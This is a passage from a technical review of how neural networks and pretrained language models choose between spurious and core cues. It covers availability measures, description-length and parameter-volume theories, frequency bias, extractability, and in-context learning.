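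The gap between the two cues is much wider than it appears from these figures. Even if the digits had no effect on the average images, the two digit classes would differ in colour, because one is 90% red and the other 90% green. The difference between their averages would be 0.8 times the difference between the colour groups, so it would account for 0.64 times as much of the variance, or about 16.3%. Colour can therefore account for almost all of the digit's 16.61%.

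Colour ranked first by share of variance, and the network learned it first. But in the same experiments, digit class became dominant later in training. The measure therefore predicted which cue the network would learn early, but not which it would finally prefer.

### A single pixel

A network can adopt a cue that occupies very little of the image. Hermann and colleagues cite experiments by Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) in which networks classified images by individual diagnostic pixels rather than by their larger content. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, one pixel covers 0.002% of the area. If availability depended only on area, a network should rely on almost any visible object rather than on such a pixel.

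Nesting can explain why a network relies on a single pixel instead of an aeroplane. A pixel that always appears in the same place has very low amplification but takes only one weight to detect, whereas an aeroplane has high amplification but takes many layers to recognise in any position. The framework includes both factors but does not specify how to weigh them against each other, so it can explain the network's preference for the pixel only after the fact.

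The share of variance works better in this case. If the objects appear in random positions, the average image of each class is a similar blur, and shape explains hardly any of the variance. A single fixed pixel can easily explain more. But because the measure depends on class averages, it is useless for comparing two complex cues. The five-slab and seven-slab cues are both symmetrical about zero, so within each cue the classes have the same average and the cue explains none of the variance, yet networks consistently preferred the five-slab cue.

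Lim and colleagues varied the patch in Patched-MNIST from one pixel to 7 × 7 pixels and found that its availability score rose with its size. They don't report how much the networks relied on each size of patch, so the result shows that the score responds to area but not that it predicts reliance. Their theory also allows a small cue to matter more than its speed of learning suggests. A cluster whose centre is close to zero may produce a small eigenvalue, and so be learned slowly, but still strongly influence the final boundary if it contains many examples.

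Availability also depends on the learner. *Feature blindness* (2022), a later study from Malhotra's group, found that people relied on shape or overall colour and struggled to learn small local cues that were highly diagnostic. In one experiment, participants couldn't classify objects by the location of a patch or the colour of a segment even after these cues were pointed out. People may therefore be poor judges of which small details a network will easily learn to use.

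### Whether availability is measured independently of the choice

Saying that a network adopted a cue because it was available explains nothing if the adoption is the only evidence of availability. Hermann and colleagues avoid this problem in their artificial data by setting the amplification before training. Their first Waterbirds experiment is more open to the objection, because they inferred the background's availability from the networks' excessive reliance on it. They then changed the background, which gave them an independent test in which they could predict whether reliance should rise or fall.

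For Waterbirds and CelebA, Lim and colleagues defined the shortcut label from the trained network's predictions. They divided the test images into groups by true label and background, and gave each group the label that the network predicted for most of its images. The network correctly classified 93% of waterbirds on water, but only 47% of those on land. The shortcut label was therefore the same as the true label, except that waterbirds on land counted as landbirds. The two labels agreed on 98.7% of the training images, and the network was almost evenly split on the group where they differed. Its answers matched the shortcut label slightly better than the true one, as expected for a label based on its predictions.

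The timing of the measurement is a similar problem. The kernel of a network of ordinary width changes during training, so a score taken after 1,000 steps may already reflect what the network has learned. A forecast would need a score taken before training, which is when Hermann and Lampinen measured linear decodability.

The results are less favourable where the researchers defined the shortcut without looking at the network's predictions. On Colored-MNIST and Patched-MNIST, the shortcut label was the colour or the patch. The colour or patch had higher availability than the digit, but the networks' answers matched the shortcut label more closely than the true label only early in training. By the end of training, the networks on Colored-MNIST classified about 92% of test images correctly, although colour alone gave the right answer for only half of them.

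Availability failed most clearly as a predictor on a version of Waterbirds with birds 40% smaller and a network without pretraining. Lim and colleagues tested the background as a label and found that its availability was consistently lower than the true label's, yet the network's answers on test images matched the background better. They traced this to a second shortcut: 78% of the training images showed landbirds, so the network first learned to call every bird a landbird, and the true label was closer to that uniform answer than the background was. They suspect the network eventually relied on the background because its predictivity was 95%, against 78% for the uniform answer.

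## Description length, parameter volume and frequency as predictors

Availability and predictivity are measured in different units, so a forecaster can't use an availability score alone to predict when a network will adopt the easier cue. One theory treats learning as data compression, which lets it express both in bits and add them. Of two related theories, one uses the share of all weight settings that produce a rule, and the other uses how rapidly the rule's output varies with the input.

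### Bits for the rule and bits for the labels

Marty and colleagues start from a communication problem in which a sender and a receiver both have the training images, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In a *two-part code*, the sender first transmits a rule for predicting the labels, then the remaining information needed to determine them. If the rule gives the right label a probability of $q$, that label takes $-\log_2 q$ bits to send. This is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 (a pure guess between two labels), and 3.3 bits for 0.1.

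When labels are noisy, even the best possible predictor needs some bits for each one. That cost is the same whichever rule the sender chooses, so only the excess matters. Let $L$ be the number of bits that describe the rule, $d$ its average excess bits per example and $N$ the number of training examples. The expected total, leaving out the unavoidable bits, is

$$J_N=L+Nd.$$

According to the theory, a trained network follows the rule with the smallest total. Suppose a spurious rule takes 200 bits to describe and leaves 0.30 excess bits per example, while the core rule takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.05. The totals are equal at

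$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{core}}-L_{\text{spurious}}}{d_{\text{spurious}}-d_{\text{core}}}=\frac{2000-200}{0.30-0.05}=7200.$$

With 1,000 examples, the spurious rule takes 500 bits in total and the core rule takes 2,050. With 20,000 examples, the spurious rule takes 6,200 bits and the core rule takes 3,000. The order reverses because the core rule's extra 1,800 bits are counted only once, while the spurious rule takes an extra 0.25 bits for every example.

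Predictivity translates directly into bits. If a cue gives the right label with frequency $\rho$ and its errors follow no pattern, each label costs

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

This is 0.81 bits at a predictivity of 75%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.14 at 98%. If two shortcuts are equally simple, one with 98% predictivity should therefore remain preferred to a perfect but more complicated core cue for nearly six times as many examples as one with 75%.

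The same arithmetic applies to Hermann and Lampinen's 256 strings of ones and zeros. The network preferred an easy cue that was right 80% of the time to an XOR cue that was right 90% of the time, but it did not prefer the easy cue when that cue was no better than chance. Compared with following the easy cue, following the XOR cue saves about 65 bits in the first case and 136 in the second. The theory fits both outcomes if the XOR rule takes between 65 and 136 bits more to describe than the easy rule. Testing the theory this way would require measuring that difference independently.

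### Learning speed as a measure of length

In principle, $L$ is the length of the shortest program for the rule, which is uncomputable, so Marty and colleagues estimate it by *prequential coding*. The sender and receiver now also share the same training program. The sender transmits the labels one at a time, and both sides encode each label with a network trained on all the earlier ones. After the last label, the receiver can train the final network without further information, so the message has transmitted the network as well as the labels. Subtracting what the labels would have cost under the final network leaves the cost of the network itself:

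$$L(p_N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)+\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)\big].$$

Here $p_i$ is the network trained on the first $i-1$ examples and $p_N$ is the final one. A rule is simple by this measure if the network learns it from few examples. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) shows that minimising a prequential code amounts to jointly minimising a model's training error and complexity.

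As an invented example, suppose a network learning to recognise digits needs 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.6 for the next 100, 0.4 for the next 200, 0.2 for the next 400 and 0.1 from then on. The estimated length of the digit rule is the total excess over the final 0.1, which is 90 + 50 + 60 + 40 = 240 bits. A colour rule with a predictivity of 75% might reach its final rate of 0.81 bits per label after 20 examples, so it is about 4 bits long. The digit rule then becomes the shorter description at about 330 examples.

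That figure is too high, because a network can also learn the digits partially. If it stops after the first 100 examples, the digit rule is 40 bits long and leaves 0.6 bits per label to encode, which already gives a shorter total description than colour at about 170 examples. Marty and colleagues therefore include partially learned rules among the candidates, and predict that the network will switch cues when a different cue first gives the shortest description.

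To get a learning curve for a single cue, they randomly shuffle everything else in the images, so the network can learn only from that cue. Retraining after every label would take far too long, so they retrain at a few increasingly spaced dataset sizes. Each point still requires training a network from scratch. They describe the computation required as extreme, which is why they used small images and a plain feedforward network with two hidden layers of 256 units.

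### Colour, digits and watermarks

The test images are handwritten digits from a set of 280,000, and the network has to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Each image belongs to one of two groups, called environments. In one environment, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are swapped. Some images also have a watermark, a random pattern of 32 black or white pixels in the rightmost column, and each environment has its own bank of patterns. The two main experiments test whether the network uses the digit or an alternative rule, which is easier than recognising the digit in the first experiment and harder in the second.

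| | Digit against colour | Digit against watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images in the second environment | 25% | 50% |
| Labels flipped at random | None | 15% |
| Watermark patterns per environment | None | 50 |
| Accuracy of the digit | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the rival rule | 75%, from colour | 100%, from colour and watermark together |

In the second experiment, neither the watermark nor colour alone predicts the label, because the environments are equally common. The watermark identifies the environment, and environment and colour together determine every label, including the flipped ones. Scoring each cue separately would rate both as uninformative. The compression theory can account for the combination because it scores rules, which may use several cues at once.

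In the first experiment, the theory predicts that the network will follow colour when it has few examples and the digit when it has many. In the second, the network should follow the digit at moderate dataset sizes and switch to the watermark rule once it has enough data to learn 100 patterns. Marty and colleagues trained new networks at each dataset size and located the observed switch at the size where randomising one cue began to reduce accuracy more than randomising the other. They report that the observed switch coincided with the predicted one in both experiments, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

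The two switches define a range of dataset sizes in which the theory predicts the core cue. We can show this by adding a third rule to the earlier example. This rule takes 12,000 bits to describe and leaves no excess bits, but it depends on something like a watermark that won't carry over to new data.

| Training examples | Spurious rule, total bits | Core rule, total bits | Third rule, total bits |
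|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,050 | 12,000 |
| 7,200 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 12,000 |
| 50,000 | 15,200 | 4,500 | 12,000 |
| 200,000 | 60,200 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 300,000 | 90,200 | 17,000 | 12,000 |

The core rule gives the shortest description between 7,200 and 200,000 examples. More data first protects the network from one shortcut and later exposes it to another, so Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can sometimes help. If the third rule took only 2,300 bits, the core rule would never give the shortest description, and the network would switch directly from the spurious rule to the third at 7,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the two ends of the range in separate experiments, one without watermarks and the other without a useful colour cue. They didn't report a network passing through all three rules on one dataset.

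Marty and colleagues then varied the tasks and compared the predicted and observed switching points, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.976. Their published code varies the share of flipped labels, the strength of the colour cue and the number of watermark patterns, which ranges from 1 to 100 per environment. Neither the paper nor the code's description gives the number of configurations behind the correlation, and the paper doesn't state whether the correlation uses the numbers of examples or their logarithms. If it uses the raw numbers, a few very late switches could produce a high correlation even if the early ones were predicted badly, because the switching points may span several orders of magnitude.

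A correlation also can't show that the predicted values are accurate, because it would be just as strong if every prediction were five times too high. Marty and colleagues plot the points against a line of perfect agreement and describe them as close to it, which is better evidence, but they don't report an average error.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the number of watermark patterns affects the switch to the watermark rule. The main text predicts that a larger bank of patterns will delay the switch, but a figure caption says the switch comes earlier. The caption is almost certainly a slip, because more patterns make the watermark rule longer, and a longer rule can only raise the switching point in the formula for $N^*$. Earlier observed switches would also be hard to reconcile with so high a correlation.

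The larger difficulty for a forecaster is that the theory compares only rules that somebody has already named. Marty and colleagues kept their candidates strictly separate, so that no rule used both the digit and the colour, and they acknowledge that a real network may blend several partly predictive cues. As in Scimeca and colleagues' procedure, each candidate also needs its own training runs, so the compute required rises with every candidate. An evaluator could use the same images to test a finished network directly, so the theory adds only a forecast for dataset sizes at which nobody has yet trained the full network.

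### How many weight settings give each rule

The *parameter volume* of a rule is the share of weight settings that produce it, or equivalently the probability that random weights do. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured these shares for a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) possible rules.

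They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each labelling appeared. The probability of the labelling in rank $r$ closely followed

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})}.$$

This formula gives the most common labelling a probability of about 1% and the rarest a probability about 39 orders of magnitude lower. Most of that range is extrapolated, since ten billion samples are too few to measure a probability much below one in ten billion. All the common labellings were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could write their 128 outputs in a short code. This agrees with the bound on random weights that Scimeca and colleagues later borrowed.

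Training doesn't draw weights at random, however, so Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that it picks almost evenly among the weights that fit the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different starting weights. They measured how often the copies produced each labelling of a fixed set of test inputs, and estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce the same labelling. The two probabilities correlated strongly for several architectures, training algorithms and datasets. The training algorithm, batch size and learning rate also had smaller effects on which labelling a network reached.

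A correlation between volume and outcome might have some other cause, so it helps to change the volumes and see what happens. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using networks of tanh units, whose preference for simple functions weakens when the random weights have a wider spread. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a labelling roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. The number of labellings doubles with each bit, so the two effects cancelled and random networks were about equally likely to produce simple or complex labellings. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest labellings were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average one, but there were so many complex labellings that random networks nearly always produced one of those.

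They then trained both kinds of network on half of the 128 inputs. When the target was simple, the networks with the narrower spread of random weights made far fewer mistakes on the other half. These networks usually learned a rule simpler than the target, while the others usually learned a more complex one. Widening the spread also reduced accuracy on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

For the small network, Mingard and colleagues forecast how complex the functions learned in training would be. A function that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random training examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. They multiplied this by the probability of each level of complexity under random weights, and the result closely matched the complexity of the functions learned over 1,000 training runs. The forecast doesn't identify which cue a network will follow, because two functions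 of equal complexity can follow different cues.

### What volume predicts about cues

Suppose that colour and shape both predict every label and that the colour rule is ten bits shorter. If each extra bit halves a rule's volume, colour rules fill 1,024 times as much of the weight space as shape rules, and nearly every random seed should lead to colour. If the colour rule is only one bit shorter, about one run in three should lead to shape. A forecaster who doesn't know the seed can therefore use volume to estimate the probability of each cue. This fits the finding by Shah and colleagues that networks adopted different cues from run to run when all the cues had five slabs, but consistently adopted the same one when one cue was simpler.

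For imperfect cues, the volume account is close to the two-part code. A network that follows colour and still fits every training label must memorise the exceptions. Specifying which $k$ of $N$ examples are exceptions takes about $N\,H(k/N)$ bits, the same number the two-part code uses to encode the labels under an imperfect cue. The two theories should therefore predict the same switch if both assign each rule the same length and volume halves with each bit.

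Neither condition can be assumed to hold. The bound on a function's probability is only an upper limit, so a function with a short program may still have a small volume. For example, a short program can check whether a string contains an odd number of ones, but changing any one digit changes the answer, and a network may need many examples to learn the rule. A prequential code would then give the rule a long description. Scimeca and colleagues' basin estimates also ranked size and shape in the wrong order.

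The evidence that training follows volume comes from test inputs of the same kind as the training inputs, where rival cues mostly agree. The pattern may not hold where the cues conflict, as they do on blue circles and red squares. Training may also change a network's internal features, a process that Mingard and colleagues say is still poorly understood even for very wide networks. If two cues have similar volumes, such effects of training could determine which one the network adopts.

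### Frequency of the rule and frequency in the image

A third predictor comes from *spectral bias*, the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. If the target is the sum of a slow wave and a fast one, a network usually fits the slow wave first. This agrees with the results on linear and slab cues, because the label changes once along a linear cue and four times along a five-slab cue, which gives the linear rule the lower frequency.

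In work on images, "frequency" also describes how quickly brightness or colour changes from one pixel to the next. A gradual shadow has a low frequency and the weave of a cloth a high one. The two kinds of frequency are independent. The average brightness of an image is its lowest-frequency component, but a rule whose label alternates five times as brightness increases is a high-frequency function. Conversely, a fine stripe pattern in a fixed position has a high image frequency, but a single weighted sum of pixels can detect it.

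In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied frequency in the image. Their tasks, which include classifying tissue samples, textiles and types of ground, depend more on fine patterns than on outlines. They wrote each image as a sum of wave patterns, grouped these by frequency, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on images with some groups removed. They also removed single groups from the test images to measure how much each contributed to accuracy.

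Networks trained on complete images depended mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies. Removing some of those frequencies from the training images and the ordinary test images raised test accuracy by up to 10%. A complete image contains all the information in a reduced one, so an ideal learner could not have gained from the removal. The networks had relied on less predictive information when better information was available, just as Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a 95% linear cue instead of perfect seven-slab cues. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects, the gain was only 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3%.

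Artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, reduced the accuracy of the networks trained on complete texture images by as much as 70%. Removing the low frequencies recovered up to 40%. Blur, which mainly alters high frequencies, did little harm to the original networks. Şirin and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a smaller convolutional network and two vision transformers, so the preference doesn't depend on one architecture.

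Networks may favor low-frequency components because they are amplified, rather than because of their frequency. Low frequencies carry most of the variation in ordinary images, so they are heavily amplified in the sense of Hermann and colleagues. An experiment could separate the two explanations by reducing the low frequencies to the same strength as the high ones. If the networks then used the high frequencies, amplification would be the better predictor. Strength also affects the measurement of reliance, because deleting a strong component changes a test image more than deleting a weak one.

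### A frequency score for a whole network

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, use image frequency to measure how strongly a network prefers simple functions. Earlier measures changed one image gradually into another and recorded how much the network's scores varied on the way. Chang and colleagues object that a large variation may come from a complicated function or from a simple one with large outputs. To avoid this, they change only one band of frequencies at a time and compare the bands:

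$$R=\frac{S_{\text{low}}}{S_{\text{high}}}.$$

Here $S$ is the average variation in the score for a given amount of change in the image. The low band covers the bottom 25% of the frequency range and the high band the top 20%. A larger $R$ is supposed to mean a stronger simplicity bias. Multiplying all the outputs by ten leaves $R$ unchanged.

The ratio was tested on versions of CLIP modified in ways that should make their functions simpler. Smoothing the activation function of the ResNet-50 version raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, mostly because sensitivity to high frequencies fell from 2.06 to 1.33. Sensitivity to low frequencies hardly changed, falling from 3.28 to 3.22, and the older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. In the ResNet-101 version, the ratio rose from 0.57 to 1.34 but dipped along the way, so it doesn't always rise as the modification gets stronger.

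The theoretical part of the paper defines complexity by the derivatives of the network's function, which is close to the first meaning of frequency, while the ratio measures the second. Chang and colleagues connect the two by arguing that low frequencies correspond to gradual changes in an image, so sensitivity to low frequencies reflects a preference for simple solutions. The fixed stripe pattern is a counterexample, because a network that used a simple linear rule to detect the stripes would get a low ratio. The ratio also describes a whole network, so it can't be used to rank a hospital's film marker against the sharpness of the X-ray unless somebody works out which frequencies each cue occupies.

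### Where the measures disagree

The studies didn't score the same cues, but the definitions are clear enough to show where the rankings would differ. The table gives the expected result for four cues, assuming each cue appears in the same place in every image.

| Cue | Bits needed to learn the rule | Frequency of the rule | Frequency in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall colour, red or blue | Few | Low | Low |
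| Overall brightness, with the label alternating over five ranges | More | High | Low |
| One fine stripe pattern, present or absent | Few | Low | High |
| 100 random watermarks to memorise | Many | High | High |

All three measures rank colour first and the watermarks last. They differ on the middle two rows, where image frequency ranks the alternating brightness higher and the other two rank the stripes higher. Parameter volume should usually agree with the number of bits. Amplifying a cue can let the network learn the rule from fewer examples, even though the program for the rule stays about the same length.

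Photographs provide a rough check on image frequency as a predictor. An object's outline has a lower frequency than its surface pattern, so a preference for low frequencies should put global shape ahead of texture, but convolutional networks trained on ImageNet seem to rely more on texture. Average colour has the lowest frequency, and it came first on the drawings but last on photographs, where it predicts the label poorly. Image frequency can't explain that reversal because it doesn't depend on how well a cue predicts the label.

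Only the bit counts, whether from the two-part code or from volume, make the ranking depend on the number of examples, so they can be tested against frequency on real images. If networks prefer low image frequencies because the rules based on them are quicker to learn, the benefit of removing those frequencies should shrink and eventually disappear as the training set grows, but there is no particular reason to expect this if the preference has nothing to do with description length. The textile collection that Şirin and colleagues used has 350,000 images, enough to repeat the experiment on training sets of very different sizes.

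## Cue choice in pretrained language models

Most of the networks described so far learned their task from random weights. A language model first learns to predict words in a large body of text (*pretraining*), then trains on a much smaller set of examples for a new task (*fine-tuning*). After pretraining, it may detect a grammatical property as readily as the word "the", even though the property would be complex for an untrained network. A ranking of cues based on networks trained from scratch may therefore not hold for a pretrained model.

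The compression theory allows for this because, as Marty and colleagues note, a rule's description length depends on what the learner already knows. In the earlier example, the network switched from a spurious rule of 200 bits to a core rule of 2,000 bits at 7,200 training examples. If pretraining shortened the core rule to 450 bits and changed nothing else, the switch would come at 1,000 examples. If it shortened the core rule to less than 200 bits, the network would never prefer the spurious rule.

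### Extractability and evidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about the language model BERT. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, shared words gave the right label only 90% of the time. Yet a probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, so the model represents a better cue but does not use it.

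Their hypothesis is that two quantities together predict which cue a model uses. The *evidence* is the share of fine-tuning examples in which the spurious cue appears without the core cue. The *extractability* of a cue is how few bits it takes to describe, estimated by prequential coding. They measure it in three steps:

1. They train a copy of the pretrained model to tell examples with only the spurious cue from examples with neither cue. This gives the spurious cue's description length, $L_s$.
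2. They train another copy to tell examples with both cues from examples with only the spurious cue. This gives the core cue's description length, $L_c$.
3. They compute the relative extractability, $L_s/L_c$. A value above 1 means that the core cue is the easier one to extract.

All the weights can change in both training steps, so the score, unlike linear decodability, measures how quickly the model learns to detect a cue.

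For the main test, the researchers generated English sentences from templates, and the models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The core cue was one of three grammatical rules, such as subject-verb agreement. The spurious cue was usually a surface property, such as the sentence's length or a particular word in it. There were 20 pairs of cues. Each fine-tuning set had 2,000 examples, and at first every example had both cues or neither. The researchers then replaced between 0% and 50% of the examples with ones that had only the spurious cue, and recorded the lowest percentage at which a model classified the test sentences almost perfectly.

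If the hypothesis is right, models should need less evidence when the core cue is relatively easy to extract, so the correlation should be negative. The table gives rank correlations across the 20 pairs. BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 are pretrained transformers, and the last row shows a smaller network in which only the word vectors are pretrained.

| Model | Evidence needed against $L_s/L_c$ | Evidence needed against $L_c$ alone |
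|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| Word vectors only | −0.58 | 0.36 |

When the core cue was easier to extract, models followed it even if the two cues matched in every training example. The result for the word vectors is less certain, because that network could learn only 11 of the 20 core cues even in isolation. With a similar measure of extractability, based on the area under the loss curve, the correlation disappeared for that network but stayed between −0.56 and −0.81 for the four transformers.

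For RoBERTa and GPT-2, $L_c$ alone hardly predicts the evidence needed, so the ease of the spurious cue clearly matters too. The score is therefore not just a second measurement of the outcome, although the two overlap. To reach the target accuracy, a model must separate examples with both cues from examples with only the spurious one, and step 2 measures how fast it learns to do that.

A harder objection to answer is that the test doesn't show which rule the models learned. The rule "grammatical only if both cues are present" fits every training example at every level of evidence. The test sentences had both cues, neither cue or only the spurious one, so a model using this rule would also get a perfect score. Lovering and colleagues were able to include examples with only the core cue in a separate experiment, which trained small networks from scratch on sequences of numbers. Those networks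 learned to recognise the core cue when it appeared with the spurious cue, but not always when it appeared alone.

A rank correlation also gives no threshold. The compression theory suggests one, since it can express the evidence in bits. If a share $p$ of the examples has only the spurious cue and the rest divide equally between both cues and neither, a model that follows the spurious cue leaves

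$$\frac{1+p}{2}\,H\!\left(\frac{2p}{1+p}\right)$$

excess bits per example, where $H$ is the cost of a label under an imperfect cue, as before. For 2,000 examples this comes to 21 bits at $p=0.1\%$, 142 at 1% and 476 at 5%. A core rule that takes 100 bits more than the spurious one should therefore lose at 0.1% and win at 1%. Lovering and colleagues didn't make forecasts of this kind. They also caution that they haven't shown extractability to be the cause of a model's choice, and suggest changing it by training on an intermediate task before fine-tuning.

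### The same predictor with rewards in place of labels

Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, which gives the model a numerical reward for the text it produces. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested the same hypothesis in this setting, so here the prediction clearly came before the result. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review in a positive tone if the prompt had the core cue, and in a negative tone otherwise. The table shows four of their six pairs. The last column gives the share of prompts that had to contain only the spurious cue before GPT-2 stopped treating that cue as sufficient.

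| Core cue | Spurious cue | $L_s/L_c$ | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Rating of 6 or more out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | A hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

The order is as predicted. The two pairs left out, with ratios of 1.33 and 1.58, also needed no evidence. The first and last rows use the same two cues with their roles swapped, which shows that the result depends on the cues and not on which one the researchers call spurious.

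Models that abandoned the spurious cue did not always adopt the core cue. On prompts with only the core cue, more evidence raised the reward in the rating task, but results for most other pairs were mixed or poor. With the core cue that was hardest to extract, a high level of evidence seems to have led GPT-2 to write negative text whatever the prompt. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither cue, so a forecaster would have to allow for failed training.

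The predicted threshold in bits is far too low here. The core cue in the rating task took 207 bits and the spurious cue 117, a difference of 90. By the formula, having only the spurious cue in 1% of the 24,576 training prompts would provide about 1,700 bits of evidence, yet GPT-2 needed 5%. The formula assumes that the model sees the right label for every example, and a reward for generated text probably conveys much less information. The ratio predicted the order of the pairs under both kinds of training, but a threshold calculated for labels can't be applied to rewards.

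Like linear decodability, extractability can't be compared across networks. Lovering et al. and Cruz et al. both used a task in which the core cue is whether the first and last digits of a sequence match, and the spurious cue is the presence of a 2. The ratio was 0.001 for Lovering et al.'s network and 0.29 for a small transformer that Cruz et al. trained. The networks differed, but so did the range of numbers in the sequences.

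### How much text it takes to prefer grammar

If pretraining makes grammatical cues easier to extract, more pretraining should shift a model's preference towards them. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They pretrained three copies on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and also tested the published RoBERTa model, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. Each of the 20 fine-tuning tasks paired one of four grammatical cues, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with one of five surface cues, such as whether the sentence contains "the", and both cues predicted the label perfectly.

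The two cues conflict in the test sentences. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical cue, so it is 1 for a model that always follows grammar and −1 for one that always follows the surface cue. A model that required both cues would score 0. In further runs, the cues also conflicted in 0.1% to 1% of the training sentences, and the labels of those sentences matched the grammatical cue.

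| Words of pretraining text | Conflicting sentences at which grammar overtakes the surface cue |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Shift incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Shift already under way at 0% |

With no conflicting sentences, only the published model consistently preferred grammar, and it still often followed the surface cue. The preference therefore begins to shift between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining text. The upper end of that range comes from the published model alone, which was also pretrained on more kinds of sources than the others.

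The models could detect most of the grammatical cues long before they preferred them. When a grammatical cue was the only one that predicted the label, even models pretrained on 1 million words usually learned it almost perfectly, although two of the four cues required around 100 million words of pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent grammatical cues early in pretraining, but learn only much later that these are the cues to rely on.

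But extractability alone could explain the delay, without the model separately learning which cues matter. A cue that a model detects almost perfectly after thousands of examples may still have a description length ten times that of the word "the". More pretraining could keep reducing that length after accuracy has stopped rising. To decide between the two explanations, one could measure both description lengths in all 13 models. If the preference shifted when their ratio reached about 1, extractability would be enough to explain the delay.

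The models' preference for grammar also depended heavily on the competing surface cue. Without any conflicting examples, most models followed grammar over sentence length but strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar. When the surface cue was the presence of the word "the", the published model usually followed grammar and all the others followed the word. When capitalisation competed with irregular past verbs, the published model needed 10 conflicting sentences in 10,000 to follow the verbs, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

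*Think Twice* (2023) reports that in question answering, models with more parameters and more pretraining text mostly relied less on biased cues after fine-tuning. There were exceptions, including a large RoBERTa model's response to answer length.

### Two rules that fit the examples in a prompt

A large language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 prompts with 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on either sentiment or subject. They then tested the model on texts for which the two rules give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

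The table compares the original GPT-3 with a version that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. It gives the percentage of conflicts in which each model followed the dataset's standard label, such as sentiment, over the rival cue.

| Standard label | Rival cue | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant review | 56.1 | 92.4 |
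| Whether one sentence follows from another | Genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Shared words | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | Shared words | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Toxicity | Words in capitals | 32.4 | 48.8 |

Both models chose sentiment over a punctuation mark almost every time. A network trained from scratch would probably choose the punctuation, because an exclamation mark is a far simpler cue. But the original model followed shared words more often than the relation between two sentences, so pretrained models do not always prefer meaning to surface features. The further training reversed several preferences. Si and colleagues suggest this happened because the training exposed the model to similar tasks, though the two versions also differed in their pretraining data.

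The strength of a preference didn't predict how much evidence would overturn it. The instruction-trained model favoured sentiment over both the type of review and the punctuation mark in more than 90% of conflicts. Si and colleagues then changed half of the 16 examples so that they contradicted the sentiment rule. After this change, the model followed the type of review in 99.3% of conflicts, but punctuation in only 2.0%. Explicitly telling the model to go by the punctuation raised the latter figure only to about 15%.

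This pattern suggests that the model partly recognises a familiar task instead of working out a rule from the examples. Sorting reviews by subject is a common task, unlike sorting them by their final punctuation mark. Averaged across tasks, adding a stock sentence of explanation to each example moved the instruction-trained model 33.8 points towards the rival cue, compared with 21.1 points for contradictory examples. Extractability might still account for some of this, but Si and colleagues note that extending the measure to learning from prompts isn't straightforward.

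### Broad and narrow rules in fine-tuning

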